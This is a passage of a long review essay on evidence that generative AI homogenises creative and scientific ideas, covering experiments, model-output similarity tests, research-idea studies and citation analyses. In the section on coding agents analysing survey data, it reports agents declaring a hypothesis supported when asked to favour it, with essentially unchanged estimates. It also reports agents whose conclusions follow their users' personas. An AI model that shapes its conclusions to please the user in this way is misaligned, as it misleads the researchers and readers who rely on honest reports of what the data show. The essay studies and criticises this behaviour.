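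The estimate for diversity is fragile, since it comes from only six experiments in four studies, with 1,017 participants, and shrinks to −0.66 without one extreme result. One of the four studies compared people's stories with stories that models wrote alone, so it did not measure the effect of people using AI. Holzner and colleagues used the experiment with tyres and shoes only to compare people's creativity with that of AI, so their average for diversity excludes its contrary result.

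A later meta-analysis used more data and found a smaller effect. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations, which would make about 63% of unaided outputs more distinctive than the average output with AI. This is probably the better estimate of the two. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found that published essays and artworks became slightly less varied after AI tools spread, although a comparison over time can't rule out other causes.

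The average combines tasks with different results. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that ideas converged most when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and less in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Ashkinaze and colleagues used an open-ended exercise, which may be another reason they found no narrowing. A lawyer looking for a ground of appeal, or a biologist explaining an unexpected result, has a defined problem with many constraints, so this evidence suggests their ideas would be more likely to converge.

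### Newer models and lasting effects

Most of these experiments used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are several generations out of date. Axios reports that GPT-4's ideas were more diverse than GPT-3.5's but far less diverse than people's. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, people without AI again had the most diverse ideas, followed by people who identified a problem themselves and left the solution to the AI. The gap between people and AI may therefore be shrinking, but these results don't establish what happens when people brainstorm with the models of late 2026, which can search the literature and read a user's files.

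How people use a model may matter as much as which model they use. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants had more diverse ideas with an assistant that asked them questions than with one that supplied its ideas all at once. Their ideas became more diverse after they answered the questions.

People's ideas may stay more alike after they stop using AI. Some of the studies that de Rooij and Biskjaer analysed gave participants a new creative task without the AI, and their ideas were still more alike. According to Dolan, de Rooij and Biskjaer consider this finding preliminary because few studies address it. If it holds up, experts who close the assistant before thinking about a problem will be less independent of it than they think. Uninfluenced control groups would also be harder to find, since nearly everyone in an experiment will have used similar systems before.

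### Whether the results carry over to experts

Most participants in these experiments were lay people doing tasks that took minutes. Professionals seem to gain less in quality. Holzner and colleagues found a clear benefit from AI for lay people (g = 0.65), but none for participants from academia (−0.06) or business (−0.02). They also found a larger loss of diversity among academic participants (−1.26), which doesn't support the hope that experts keep their variety by taking fewer of the AI's suggestions. But this figure deserves little weight, because it is based on only two experiments. One is the experiment that compared stories by people from an online panel with stories that models wrote alone. The other is much more relevant, because its 310 participants from academia developed research proposals, with GPT-4 supplying ideas.

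The best evidence on experienced professionals comes from a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes how 791 employees spent a day developing solutions to real problems from their own business units, knowing that the best proposals would go to the units' leaders. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Without AI, research and development staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but with AI both groups proposed a more balanced mixture.

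Each employee's range probably grew, since the AI helped them cover ground that usually belongs to the other profession. But the author's profession made less difference to what a proposal contained, so one source of variety between employees shrank. That may suit a company that needs one workable product, but a field that relies on its chemists and statisticians to notice different things has more to lose. In the experiment, AI also raised the quality of ideas without reducing how much quality varied. Variation in quality is not the same as variety of ideas, though, because a hundred proposals could range from poor to excellent and all describe much the same product.

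In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) collected 70 one-page research proposals on machine learning and language processing from 35 student teams, some working with AI and others made up only of people. Human reviewers found no significant difference in quality, and both kinds of team improved their proposals by revising them a week later. The two kinds of team worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so a comparison of how much their ideas overlapped would mostly reflect which questions they worked on.

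Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 favoured proposals from teams with AI when it scored them, although the human reviewers had no such preference. A funder that used a model like this to sort applications could favour ideas that other models had helped to shape, and so narrow the field even if researchers' own ideas stayed varied. Human scores are also imperfect, and early research ideas are especially hard to judge. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) notes that the same person may score the same text differently on two occasions, and that this variation grows with the difficulty of the task.

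Experience does not reliably protect experts from suggestion, even though they have views of their own before they consult an assistant. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the number they rolled influenced their choice. In another study, the six most skilled of 50 mammogram readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. These experiments tested single judgements, not lists of ideas, so they cannot show how much variety a profession would lose.

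AI suggestions can also free experts from their habits. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports a laboratory experiment in which AI made designers at every level of expertise less fixated on familiar ideas while they were looking for a concept. This widened the range of ideas each designer considered, but the range across the group may not have widened if the AI led them all to the same concept.

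Experts' private information is a stronger reason to expect less convergence among them. In the brainstorming experiments, everyone had the same question and no other information, and 31 of the 36 people whom Anderson and colleagues observed pasted the question straight into ChatGPT. A lawyer can add the client's documents, and a scientist can ask about unpublished data, so their assistants have different material to work from. Scientists working on different problems could each accept the first suggestion they get and still propose different experiments. The laboratory results should apply best where many experts ask nearly the same thing, such as how to treat a much-studied disease or which topic in their field to take up next. The analysis of scientists' messages by Liao and colleagues suggests that the second kind of question is common.

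Rewards for originality should also help, but they may work too slowly. Anderson and colleagues told participants to look for ideas that no one else would think of, but their ideas were still more alike when they used ChatGPT. The participants could not know what the others had written. Kitcher's ambitious chemists, by contrast, spread out across theories because they can see which one is crowded. Scientists often learn what their rivals are working on only when a paper appears, and by then several laboratories may have spent months on the same suggestion.

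## Tests of the ideas and methods AI systems choose

Whether experts end up with the same ideas depends partly on how similar the AI's suggestions are. Researchers can test this without human participants by giving AI systems the same question many times and comparing the answers. These tests cost little to run, so they can cover far more questions than experiments with people, and they often cover newer models. They measure how much variety the expert has to choose from, but not which suggestions the expert would accept.

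### Why different models give similar answers

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It learns a probability for every possible continuation of a sentence, and the continuations that writers use most get the highest probabilities. AI companies take much of this text from the same sources, such as the public web, so their models learn similar probabilities. For example, if most writers who compare time to something compare it to a river, every company's model will learn to give that comparison the highest probability.

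Developers then train the model to give answers that people like. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people will prefer, and they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. When two answers are equally good, raters more often choose the more familiar one. Researchers call this *typicality bias*, and it makes training push the model further towards answers that were already common.

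A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ after pretraining. Suppose the reward is the answer's quality, $q(y)$, plus a bonus for familiarity, $\alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$. Developers usually limit how far training can move the model from its starting point, and $\beta$ is the strength of that limit. The best probabilities the training can reach are then

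$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,q(y)/\beta}$$

The second factor is the same for equally good answers, so only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. Suppose three such answers start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$. The exponent is then 4, and the probabilities become 87%, 11% and 2%. The effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 1.6.

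Models from different companies can therefore become similar without copying one another. They may also be trained on text that other models wrote. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) suggest that shared data and AI-written text may explain the similarity they found between models, but they did not test which of these matters.

They did find some evidence about the scoring stage. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with reward models' scores. The two agreed less when people had rated the answers about equally good. A reward model that scores one of several equally good answers higher than the rest would train a language model to overuse that answer. However, agreement also tends to fall for a purely statistical reason when answers differ little in quality, so this result only weakly supports the explanation.

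### How similar the answers are

Jiang and colleagues gave models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. Their main results cover 25 models. They measured the similarity of two answers as one minus the distance between their embeddings. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

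A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what to expect from varied answers. As a rough reference point, Jiang and colleagues give only the scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers on the same topic will score much higher. They looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

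Counting ideas avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute Jiang and colleagues' description of the answers as two clusters, but their count shows that the models strongly favoured the same metaphor. Answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested. Across all twelve, a topic's most common idea made up about half of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

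Neither group can say whether people would do better, because neither has human answers for comparison. People might choose the river just as often, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Tests of research ideas can make this comparison more easily, since published papers show what human researchers chose to work on.

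### Research ideas from the same starting papers

In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a language model write 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics in language processing. All but about 200 per topic were near-duplicates, and the model soon stopped producing new ideas when asked for more. This count is now mainly of historical interest, because it came from one 2024 model and there was no equivalent count for ideas written by people.

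Researchers made the comparison with people on a much larger scale in a 2026 experiment. They grouped papers from 12 scientific fields into 155 research areas by the earlier work each paper cited. They then drew sets of five related papers and asked an AI system to propose one new idea from each set's titles and abstracts. The experiment used five agent frameworks, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps. The simplest asked the model for an idea directly. Others had it search the literature, criticise and revise its drafts, or simulate a discussion between several researchers. Running the frameworks with five language models produced 219,655 usable ideas.

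To keep writing style from affecting the results, the researchers had a model rewrite every AI idea and every human paper in the same format before computing embeddings. The table shows three of their measures. Breadth is the average distance between two ideas in the same research area.

| | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
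| Estimated impact | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI ideas had about 8% less breadth than the papers. This gap appeared in every field except mathematics, where the AI ideas were slightly more spread out, by an amount that chance could explain. Pooling the ideas of different models raised breadth only to 0.570, closing about a third of the gap. A field whose members used several models would therefore recover some, but not most, of the lost variety, as one would expect if the models share many tendencies.

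The gap in distance is larger, at 21%, but part of it probably comes from how the comparison works. The human papers in that row are later papers that cited at least one of the five starting papers, and a paper may cite a work in passing but be about something else. The AI had only those five abstracts to work from unless its framework could search the literature. Ideas from the framework without search stayed closest to the starting papers. Searching moved the ideas further away but did little for the other measures.

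Estimated impact is the weakest of the three. The researchers scored each idea by the citation counts of the 20 human papers most similar to it. When they tried this method on human papers, the correlation between the scores and the papers' real citation counts was only 0.155.

A model labelled 90.4% of the AI ideas as containing a method that none of the starting papers had used, but only 10.5% as containing a new research question. So a chemist who consulted such a system would mostly get new ways to study questions that chemists already ask. Much ordinary research also applies new methods to old questions, so the 10.5% figure would be easier to interpret alongside the same percentage for human papers.

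These results may not hold for the best models available now. Four of the five models were small (8 to 35 billion parameters), and one of them dates from 2024. The fifth, GPT-5.4, produced only about 1% of the ideas. Its ideas scored higher than the small models' on estimated impact, matching human papers. They were also the most tightly grouped, but GPT-5.4 received fewer starting sets, and the measure used (the distance of ideas from the centre of their own group) tends to be lower for small groups.

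### A preference for combining

Sorting ideas by type can show what AI ideas have in common, which embedding distances don't. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) did this in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They used 11,683 published papers, about half from machine learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, then asked nine models to propose an idea from the titles and abstracts of those works. They took a tenth set of ideas from the papers themselves.

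They then used GPT-5.4-mini to give each idea two labels. The first classified its motivation as one of seven types, such as an unexplained result, missing evidence or two lines of work that nobody has connected. The second classified its method as one of another seven, such as a formal proof, a new measurement or a combination of existing approaches. On a sample of 150 papers, the model's labels closely matched those of two of the researchers. The last two rows of the table convert the published entropies into effective numbers of types, with a maximum of seven.

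| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate work | 12% | 47–64% |
| Method mainly combines existing approaches | 5% | 23–39% |
| Effective number of motivation types | 6.1 | 2.9–4.4 |
| Effective number of method types | 6.0 | 4.1–5.5 |

About half of the AI ideas started from the observation that two things had not been connected. A smaller share used combining as their method, though this was still several times more common than in human papers. When the researchers had a model reduce each idea to one sentence, the main verb was "integrate" for 34% of the ideas from two of the models and 2% of the human ones. Human ideas more often replaced one part of an existing method or separated two things that earlier work had mixed.

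The request itself may have encouraged the models to connect ideas. Anyone who has to produce one idea from six abstracts will be tempted to connect them. The human authors did not face that task, because the researchers chose the abstracts by working backwards from the finished paper. The original instructions also used the word "synthesize". When Chen and colleagues tried more neutral wording with two models, connecting ideas became slightly less common with one and slightly more common with the other, so the word is unlikely to be the cause. However, both versions still asked for one idea from several papers.

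The models produced slightly more connecting ideas when given summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts. Letting a model reason at length before answering also raised the share of connecting ideas, from 50% to 71% for one small model and from 52% to 59% for a larger one. Longer reasoning seems to have strengthened the models' usual tendency to produce such ideas.

The effect was stronger in machine learning than in the natural sciences. Between 59% and 82% of the machine learning ideas came from connecting separate work, compared with 24% to 54% of those based on *Nature Communications* papers. This may be because the journal's papers report laboratory work, which offers fewer chances to combine two techniques in theory, but the study doesn't test that.

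It does help with the missing human baseline, though. Two models that received the same abstracts produced ideas with an average similarity of 0.83. The human idea had a similarity of 0.72 to one model's idea and 0.78 to the other's. All three ideas responded to the same earlier work, so a shared topic can't explain why the two models' ideas were closest to each other. A shared writing style could partly explain this, even though a model had also rewritten the human ideas as proposals.

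Comparing thousands of scientists with one model at a time is the right way to assess collective range, because a widely used model may supply suggestions to those thousands of scientists. The comparison doesn't show whether a model has a narrower range than an individual scientist, since no single scientist covers all seven types evenly either.

### Proposals compared with the next year's papers

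A narrower set of ideas might not matter if it contained the good ones. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and compared their proposals with papers from 2026. The agents could search the literature for up to 20 steps before submitting a proposal. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in total.

The researchers broke each proposal and paper into five elements, including the problem, the approach and the research plan, and had a model judge which elements two documents shared. They measured variety by how many of a proposal's elements did not appear in the most similar proposals from the same group, and gave more weight to elements that papers rarely share. The table shows the results for machine learning systems, where the human papers scored 85.0%.

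| Model | Told only the research area | Given a topic and access to other agents' proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16.9% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34.9% | 71.6% |
| K2 Horizon | 48.6% | 84.6% |

When the agents were given only the area, their proposals repeated one another heavily. Assigning each agent its own topic removed most of the repetition. K2 Horizon scored 82.8% with an assigned topic, even without access to other proposals. This supports the earlier suggestion that experts who bring different problems to an assistant will get more varied ideas. Telling the agents which tasks and methods were already common in the field had no comparable effect.

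Still, no group of proposals reached the human level, and the comparison probably favors the AI. Matches are more common in larger sets, and each group had only 300 proposals, while the human sets had between 1,136 and 5,188 papers.

The proposals had little in common with what researchers did in 2026. Zhong and colleagues compared this overlap with how much human papers from the same year overlap with one another. The AI proposals reached 18% of that level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. Most of the gap remained even when the agents wrote up to 17 times as many proposals. The agents often picked the same problems as human researchers but rarely the same solutions. For example, some large models lose time fetching parts of the network from slow memory. One 2026 paper addressed this by retraining the component that chooses the parts, so that the model would reuse recent ones.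 One AI proposal had the same idea, while another left the model unchanged and used predictions of which parts it would need next.

The proposals that matched no human paper could have been good ideas that the field had overlooked, in which case AI would be widening the range. To check, the researchers asked eleven experienced reviewers to rate 192 documents, half of them AI proposals, without telling them which was which. For expected success, human papers averaged 71 out of 100, AI proposals that matched a human paper averaged 54, and those that matched none averaged 47. This suggests that most of the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than good ones the field had missed.

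This conclusion is less certain than it sounds. The reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so any prejudice against AI could have affected their scores. The human papers were also finished studies, and researchers drop many ideas before reaching that stage. A fairer comparison would use the human ideas that never became papers, but few of those are recorded. Most of the six models were also fairly small or cheap. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored above the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution.

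### Choosing methods for the same data

An AI research agent makes many choices of method, and it may make them differently each time it runs. Social scientists studied how much such differences matter among human researchers long before agents could do the work. In one well-known project, 73 teams received the same international survey data and tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

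In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent did the task 20 times, starting from scratch each time and doing everything from the research plan to the written conclusion. The researchers compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams, picked at random. In the table, a specification is one complete version of the analysis, with its own countries, variables and statistical model. The similarity of two specifications is the number of choices they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

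| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Median similarity of two specifications | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Used a multilevel model of countries and years | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| Included Eastern Europe | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Estimates with no clear effect | 59% | 77% | 61% |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the methodological diversity of the human teams and that Claude Code exceeded it. Codex did match the human teams in the number of specifications, but two of its specifications typically shared far more choices than two human ones. The conclusion is better supported for Claude Code, which produced three times as many specifications as the human teams, and these differed from one another about as much as the human ones did. Some were repeats, however. The largest group of identical specifications contained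 18 for Claude Code, 17 for Codex, and three for the human teams.

The agents widened some choices and narrowed others. Claude Code often included both the number of immigrants in a country and the yearly inflow in its main model, which none of the human teams did. Its plans also included several checks that no human plan mentioned, such as repeating the analysis with each country left out in turn. But both agents tended to use a narrower set of countries than the human teams did. The two agents resembled each other (0.55) more than either resembled the human teams (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex).

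No agent specification was identical to any human one, but this is weak evidence of independence, because exact matches can be rare even when analysts share a strong preference. Suppose an analysis involves ten yes-or-no choices, and every analyst has an 80% chance of choosing the more popular option on each. Two analysts would agree on any one choice 68% of the time, but on all ten only about 2% of the time.

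AI did better in this test than in the tests of research ideas, perhaps partly because an analysis requires so many separate decisions. Small random differences between runs add up over those decisions, whereas repeated requests for a single idea tend to produce the same one. But the study used only one question, which social scientists had already discussed at length. The agents could search the web, so some of their variety could have come from reading what people had already tried.

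### The same estimates with opposite verdicts

The AI systems' conclusions were easier to influence than their methods. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with an extra instruction to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fit the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. For Codex, the number rose from three runs out of 20 to five.

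The change came mostly from Claude Code omitting from its plans a rule for what would count as support. Some of its normal plans set such a rule in advance, for instance that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and statistically significant. With the new instruction, 12 of the 20 plans had no such rule, and in at least ten of those 12 runs Claude Code concluded in favour of the hypothesis. The instruction had almost no effect on the estimates themselves.

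Methods can become more varied while conclusions become less so, or the reverse. If most researchers in a field hope for the same result and ask their agents to find support for it, their papers could all agree even though their analyses differ. The agreement would look more convincing than it should, because readers normally trust a result more when different methods produce it.

An agent's conclusions can also depend on what it learns about the user. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) assigned agents different personas, and the agents often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. On the immigration question, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human teams with different political views. The reports passed review by a majority of human experts 78% of the time. Alizadeh and colleagues found no such shift in the estimates when they told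 their agents to believe that immigration reduces support for social policy. The two studies used different prompts, and it isn't clear why the results differ.

Agents that follow their users' beliefs would preserve disagreement in a field, but this variety has little value because two researchers who disagree politically would each get an analysis that confirms what they already thought, and neither would learn much from the data.

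### How much variation comes from using different models

Other studies also find that AI analysts disagree. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents tested hypotheses on three data sets, and independent runs often reached opposite verdicts. Their methods are hard to count because agents make choices that no one has thought to list. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 choices recovered from agents' analyses did not fit a fixed list of categories. The similarity figures for Claude Code and Codex depend on a fixed list of 174 entries drawn from the human teams' work, so they could miss some of what was new in the agents' work.

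*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) comes closest to showing what a monoculture would do. In it, 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses about trading in a large stock market fund. They disagreed about as much as human teams had. A few decisions accounted for most of the disagreement, and sometimes a single one accounted for nearly all of it. The agents ran on different Claude models, and each model family consistently tended toward certain ways of measuring things. Much of the variation therefore came from differences between models rather than chance differences between runs of the same model.

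If everyone in a field switched to one model, the variation that comes from differences between models would disappear. A field could also lose variety when its members all switch to a newer model at the same time, because they would all move from one set of model preferences to another.

The study also let agents learn from one another. After they saw the highest-rated reports, their estimates moved much closer together, though some differences remained. Human researchers copy respected papers too, but agents can read and imitate the best-rated analysis within minutes, before anyone has tried the alternatives. Zollman's simulated researchers dropped a good treatment in much the same way, after sharing two unlucky results.

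### New mathematical results

Results from autumn 2026 show that AI can do more than rearrange what experts already know. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of an error. In December, Anthropic posted a paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space leaves some smaller part of that space in place, and the paper gives a counterexample.

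The same happened with algorithms. In November, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. Researchers had spent decades looking for a method this fast that doesn't use randomness. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to check, simplify and explain them.

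These results add to the ideas mathematicians and computer scientists can consider. Specialists had worked on some of these problems for decades without finding the ideas that solved them, and anyone can now use those ideas on other problems. An assistant that finds such ideas could widen the range a field considers even if it gives everyone the same suggestion, as long as the suggestion is new to the field.

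The number of problems an AI system solves does not settle how varied its ideas are, because a system can solve many problems with few approaches. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A system with only one approach, which happened to work on 9% of open problems, would solve about 360 of these. A thousand mathematicians using that system would all solve the same 360 and fail on the rest. The real model surely has more than one approach, but we can't tell how many from the number of problems it solved.

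Mathematics is also unusual in how easily people can tell a good idea from a bad one. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can make a hundred similar attempts and lose little if 99 fail. A biologist who gets a hundred similar hypotheses may need months in the laboratory to test one of them, and lawyers may never learn whether a different argument would have won. Experts in those fields have to choose among untested suggestions, so a lack of variety would do more harm. In the experiment with 219,655 ideas, mathematics was also the only field where AI ideas were not narrower than human papers, which is another reason not to assume that its results will hold in other fields.

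A better test would give the same unsolved problem to one model many times and to mathematicians working separately, then count the approaches each group tries, including those that fail. The published manuscripts contain mostly successes. They also show little about which questions AI would choose to raise, because people chose the problems.

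## What publication records show about science

Published papers show what scientists ended up studying and citing, which tests of AI output do not. The records cover millions of people over many years, but they leave out abandoned ideas and rarely show which tools the scientists used.

### When journals went online

Long before chat assistants, researchers used publication records to argue about the effects of online journals. Scientists who had browsed the contents pages of a few print journals could now search for a topic online and follow links from a paper to those it cited. Evans (2008) examined whether this changed which papers they used in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*.

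Evans, a sociologist, combined citation records for 34 million articles with records of which journal issues were online in each year from 1998 to 2005. Because journals differ in many ways, he compared each journal and each subfield only with itself as more of its issues came online. He also adjusted for the year and for the length of the citing articles and their reference lists.

In one study, scientists cited 14% fewer distinct articles with each extra year of issues free online, and they also cited newer work. The study's model predicts that with five more years of issues available both free and by subscription, the number of distinct articles cited would fall from 600 to 200 for an average journal and from 25,000 to 15,000 for an average subfield.

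Evans measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each article's share of all citations. One divided by this index is another kind of effective number. Ten more years of issues in subscription archives raised the index for an average journal from 0.088 to 0.105, equivalent to a drop from 11.4 equally cited articles to 9.5. Free access slightly lowered the index within journals, so the evidence on concentration is less consistent than the evidence on the number of articles cited.

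Evans suggested that print had helped scientists because it was badly indexed. Someone looking for one article in a bound volume would skim others on unrelated subjects, while a link leads straight to what other people already cite. This may explain why his result differs from Kuh's prediction that search would make lawyers' choices more varied. The printed legal digest sent lawyers with similar problems to the same headings, but printed journals had no such headings, so scientists could end up reading different articles.

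Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, reached the opposite conclusion. They counted the citations that more than 27 million papers received in the two and five years after publication. In medicine, 80% of the citations received in the first two years went to the most-cited 24% of papers from 1990, compared with the most-cited 33% of papers from 2005. That percentage of papers rose from 23% to 28% in the natural sciences and engineering, and from 19% to 28% in the social sciences. The share of papers that nobody cited fell. Only the humanities showed no clear trend.

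Both results can be true, because the number of different articles scientists cited rose every year in Evans's data too. He estimated how much more it would have risen if the journals had not gone online. Suppose the scientists in a field cited 1,000 different papers in 1995 and 1,500 in 2005, but would have cited 1,800 in 2005 if they had kept using print. Larivière and colleagues would report a gain of 500, and Evans would report a loss of 300.

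Larivière and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on which articles were online, but argue that Evans's effect must be marginal or an artefact because most journals were online by then and citations kept spreading out. This doesn't follow, because something else, such as longer reference lists, could have outweighed the effect. If citations were distributed at random, 63% of papers would get at least one when the average was one per paper, and 86% when the average was two. Evans adjusted for the length of reference lists, but Larivière and colleagues did not.

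Evans's estimate has weaknesses too. Comparing a journal with itself removes fixed differences between journals, but not the effects of other changes that happened while it was going online. The size of the estimate is also hard to believe, because the number of cited articles kept rising. If five more years of online issues really cut that number by two-thirds, something else must have been raising it very steeply.

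Researchers can also cite a narrower range of work while reading more widely. Open Access News (2008) compared Evans's result with a study by Eger, who had found that people requested many more articles when they had access to more literature. Researchers may have been looking at more articles but citing fewer of them. An AI assistant could have the same effect, and citation records would then not show some of the wider reading.

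### How much ground AI papers cover

Evans also wrote *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (*Nature*, January 2026) with Hao, Xu and Li. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify *AI-augmented papers*, meaning natural science papers that used any AI method, including older machine learning, from their titles and abstracts. It identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. The model's choices mostly matched those of experts who checked a sample, with an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect.

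To compute "knowledge extent", Hao and colleagues converted each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. They drew 1,000 AI-augmented papers at random from a discipline, averaged their vectors to find the centre, $\mathbf{c}$, and measured how far the most distant paper was from it:

$$\mathrm{KE} = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{c} \rVert, \qquad \mathbf{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{p}_i$$

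Here $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the vector of paper $i$, and $n$ is 1,000. They did the same with 1,000 other papers from the discipline and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. They call the result a "diameter", though it is closer to a radius.

The median knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller for AI-augmented papers than for other papers. It was also smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. A few unusual papers can distort this measure. However, outliers are probably not the main explanation, because AI-augmented papers also had lower entropy, which depends on the whole set of papers.

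### Why a narrower group of papers may not narrow a field

The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, not between science before and after AI or between similar scientists with and without it. The claim in the paper's abstract that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" is stronger than this comparison can support.

Almost any group of papers that share a technique will probably cover a narrower range of topics than papers that don't. For example, papers that use electron microscopes are limited to subjects that can be studied with one. Their shared technical vocabulary also brings their embeddings closer together, and the same is true of papers whose abstracts mention neural networks. Comparing AI-augmented papers with papers that share some other technique would show how much of the gap in range is specific to AI.

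Even a real difference in breadth has little effect on a field while AI-augmented papers are rare. Suppose a field spreads its papers evenly over 100 topics, and AI-augmented papers cover only the 50 topics with the most data. The table shows how the field's effective number of topics changes as AI-augmented papers replace other papers.

| AI-augmented share of papers | Effective number of topics |
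|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 0.75% | 99.997 |
| 20% | 98 |
| 50% | 88 |
| 100% | 50 |

If scientists write AI-augmented papers in addition to their other papers, no topic loses any work. The danger in this example is mostly in the future and depends on whether AI methods stay confined to the same topics when more scientists use them.

Hao and colleagues found some evidence that the availability of data helps explain why AI-augmented papers cluster. How much scientists used AI on a topic was related to the amount of data available, but had almost no relation to the topic's popularity, earlier citation impact or funding priority. This supports Messeri and Crockett's argument that AI draws scientists towards the questions it suits. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) raises the related concern that scholars may choose topics for the chance to use AI and the attention that using it brings.

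A chat assistant may not draw scientists to data-rich topics in the way Hao and colleagues describe, because a scientist needs a large data set to train a neural network but not to ask an assistant for a hypothesis. An assistant could instead narrow a field by giving many people the same suggestions.

Their study is also limited evidence about assistants because most of its data predates ChatGPT. The methods they count as AI include logistic regression and principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old that condenses many measurements into a few. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in papers published since 2023 but call that analysis preliminary. They also acknowledge that they miss AI use that researchers don't mention in their papers. If a biologist got a hypothesis from ChatGPT and didn't mention this in the title or abstract, the paper would be in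 the comparison group.

### Follow-up papers that ignore one another

Hao and colleagues also report that AI-augmented papers lead to 22% less "follow-on engagement", a measure of how often papers that cite the same work also cite one another. For example, ten papers that cite the same article form 45 pairs, and if one paper cites the other in nine of those pairs, engagement is 20%. Hao and colleagues interpret low engagement as a sign that scientists gather around a popular topic without building on each other's work. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* highlights their term for such topics, "lonely crowds".

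Another result suggests a more favourable explanation. An AI-augmented paper and the papers that cite it cover a 3.46% wider range of topics than a paper that didn't use AI and its citing papers. If an astronomer and a cardiologist use the same method for classifying images, they will cite the paper that introduced it but have no reason to cite each other. Low engagement among citing papers could therefore mean that an AI method is useful in many different areas.

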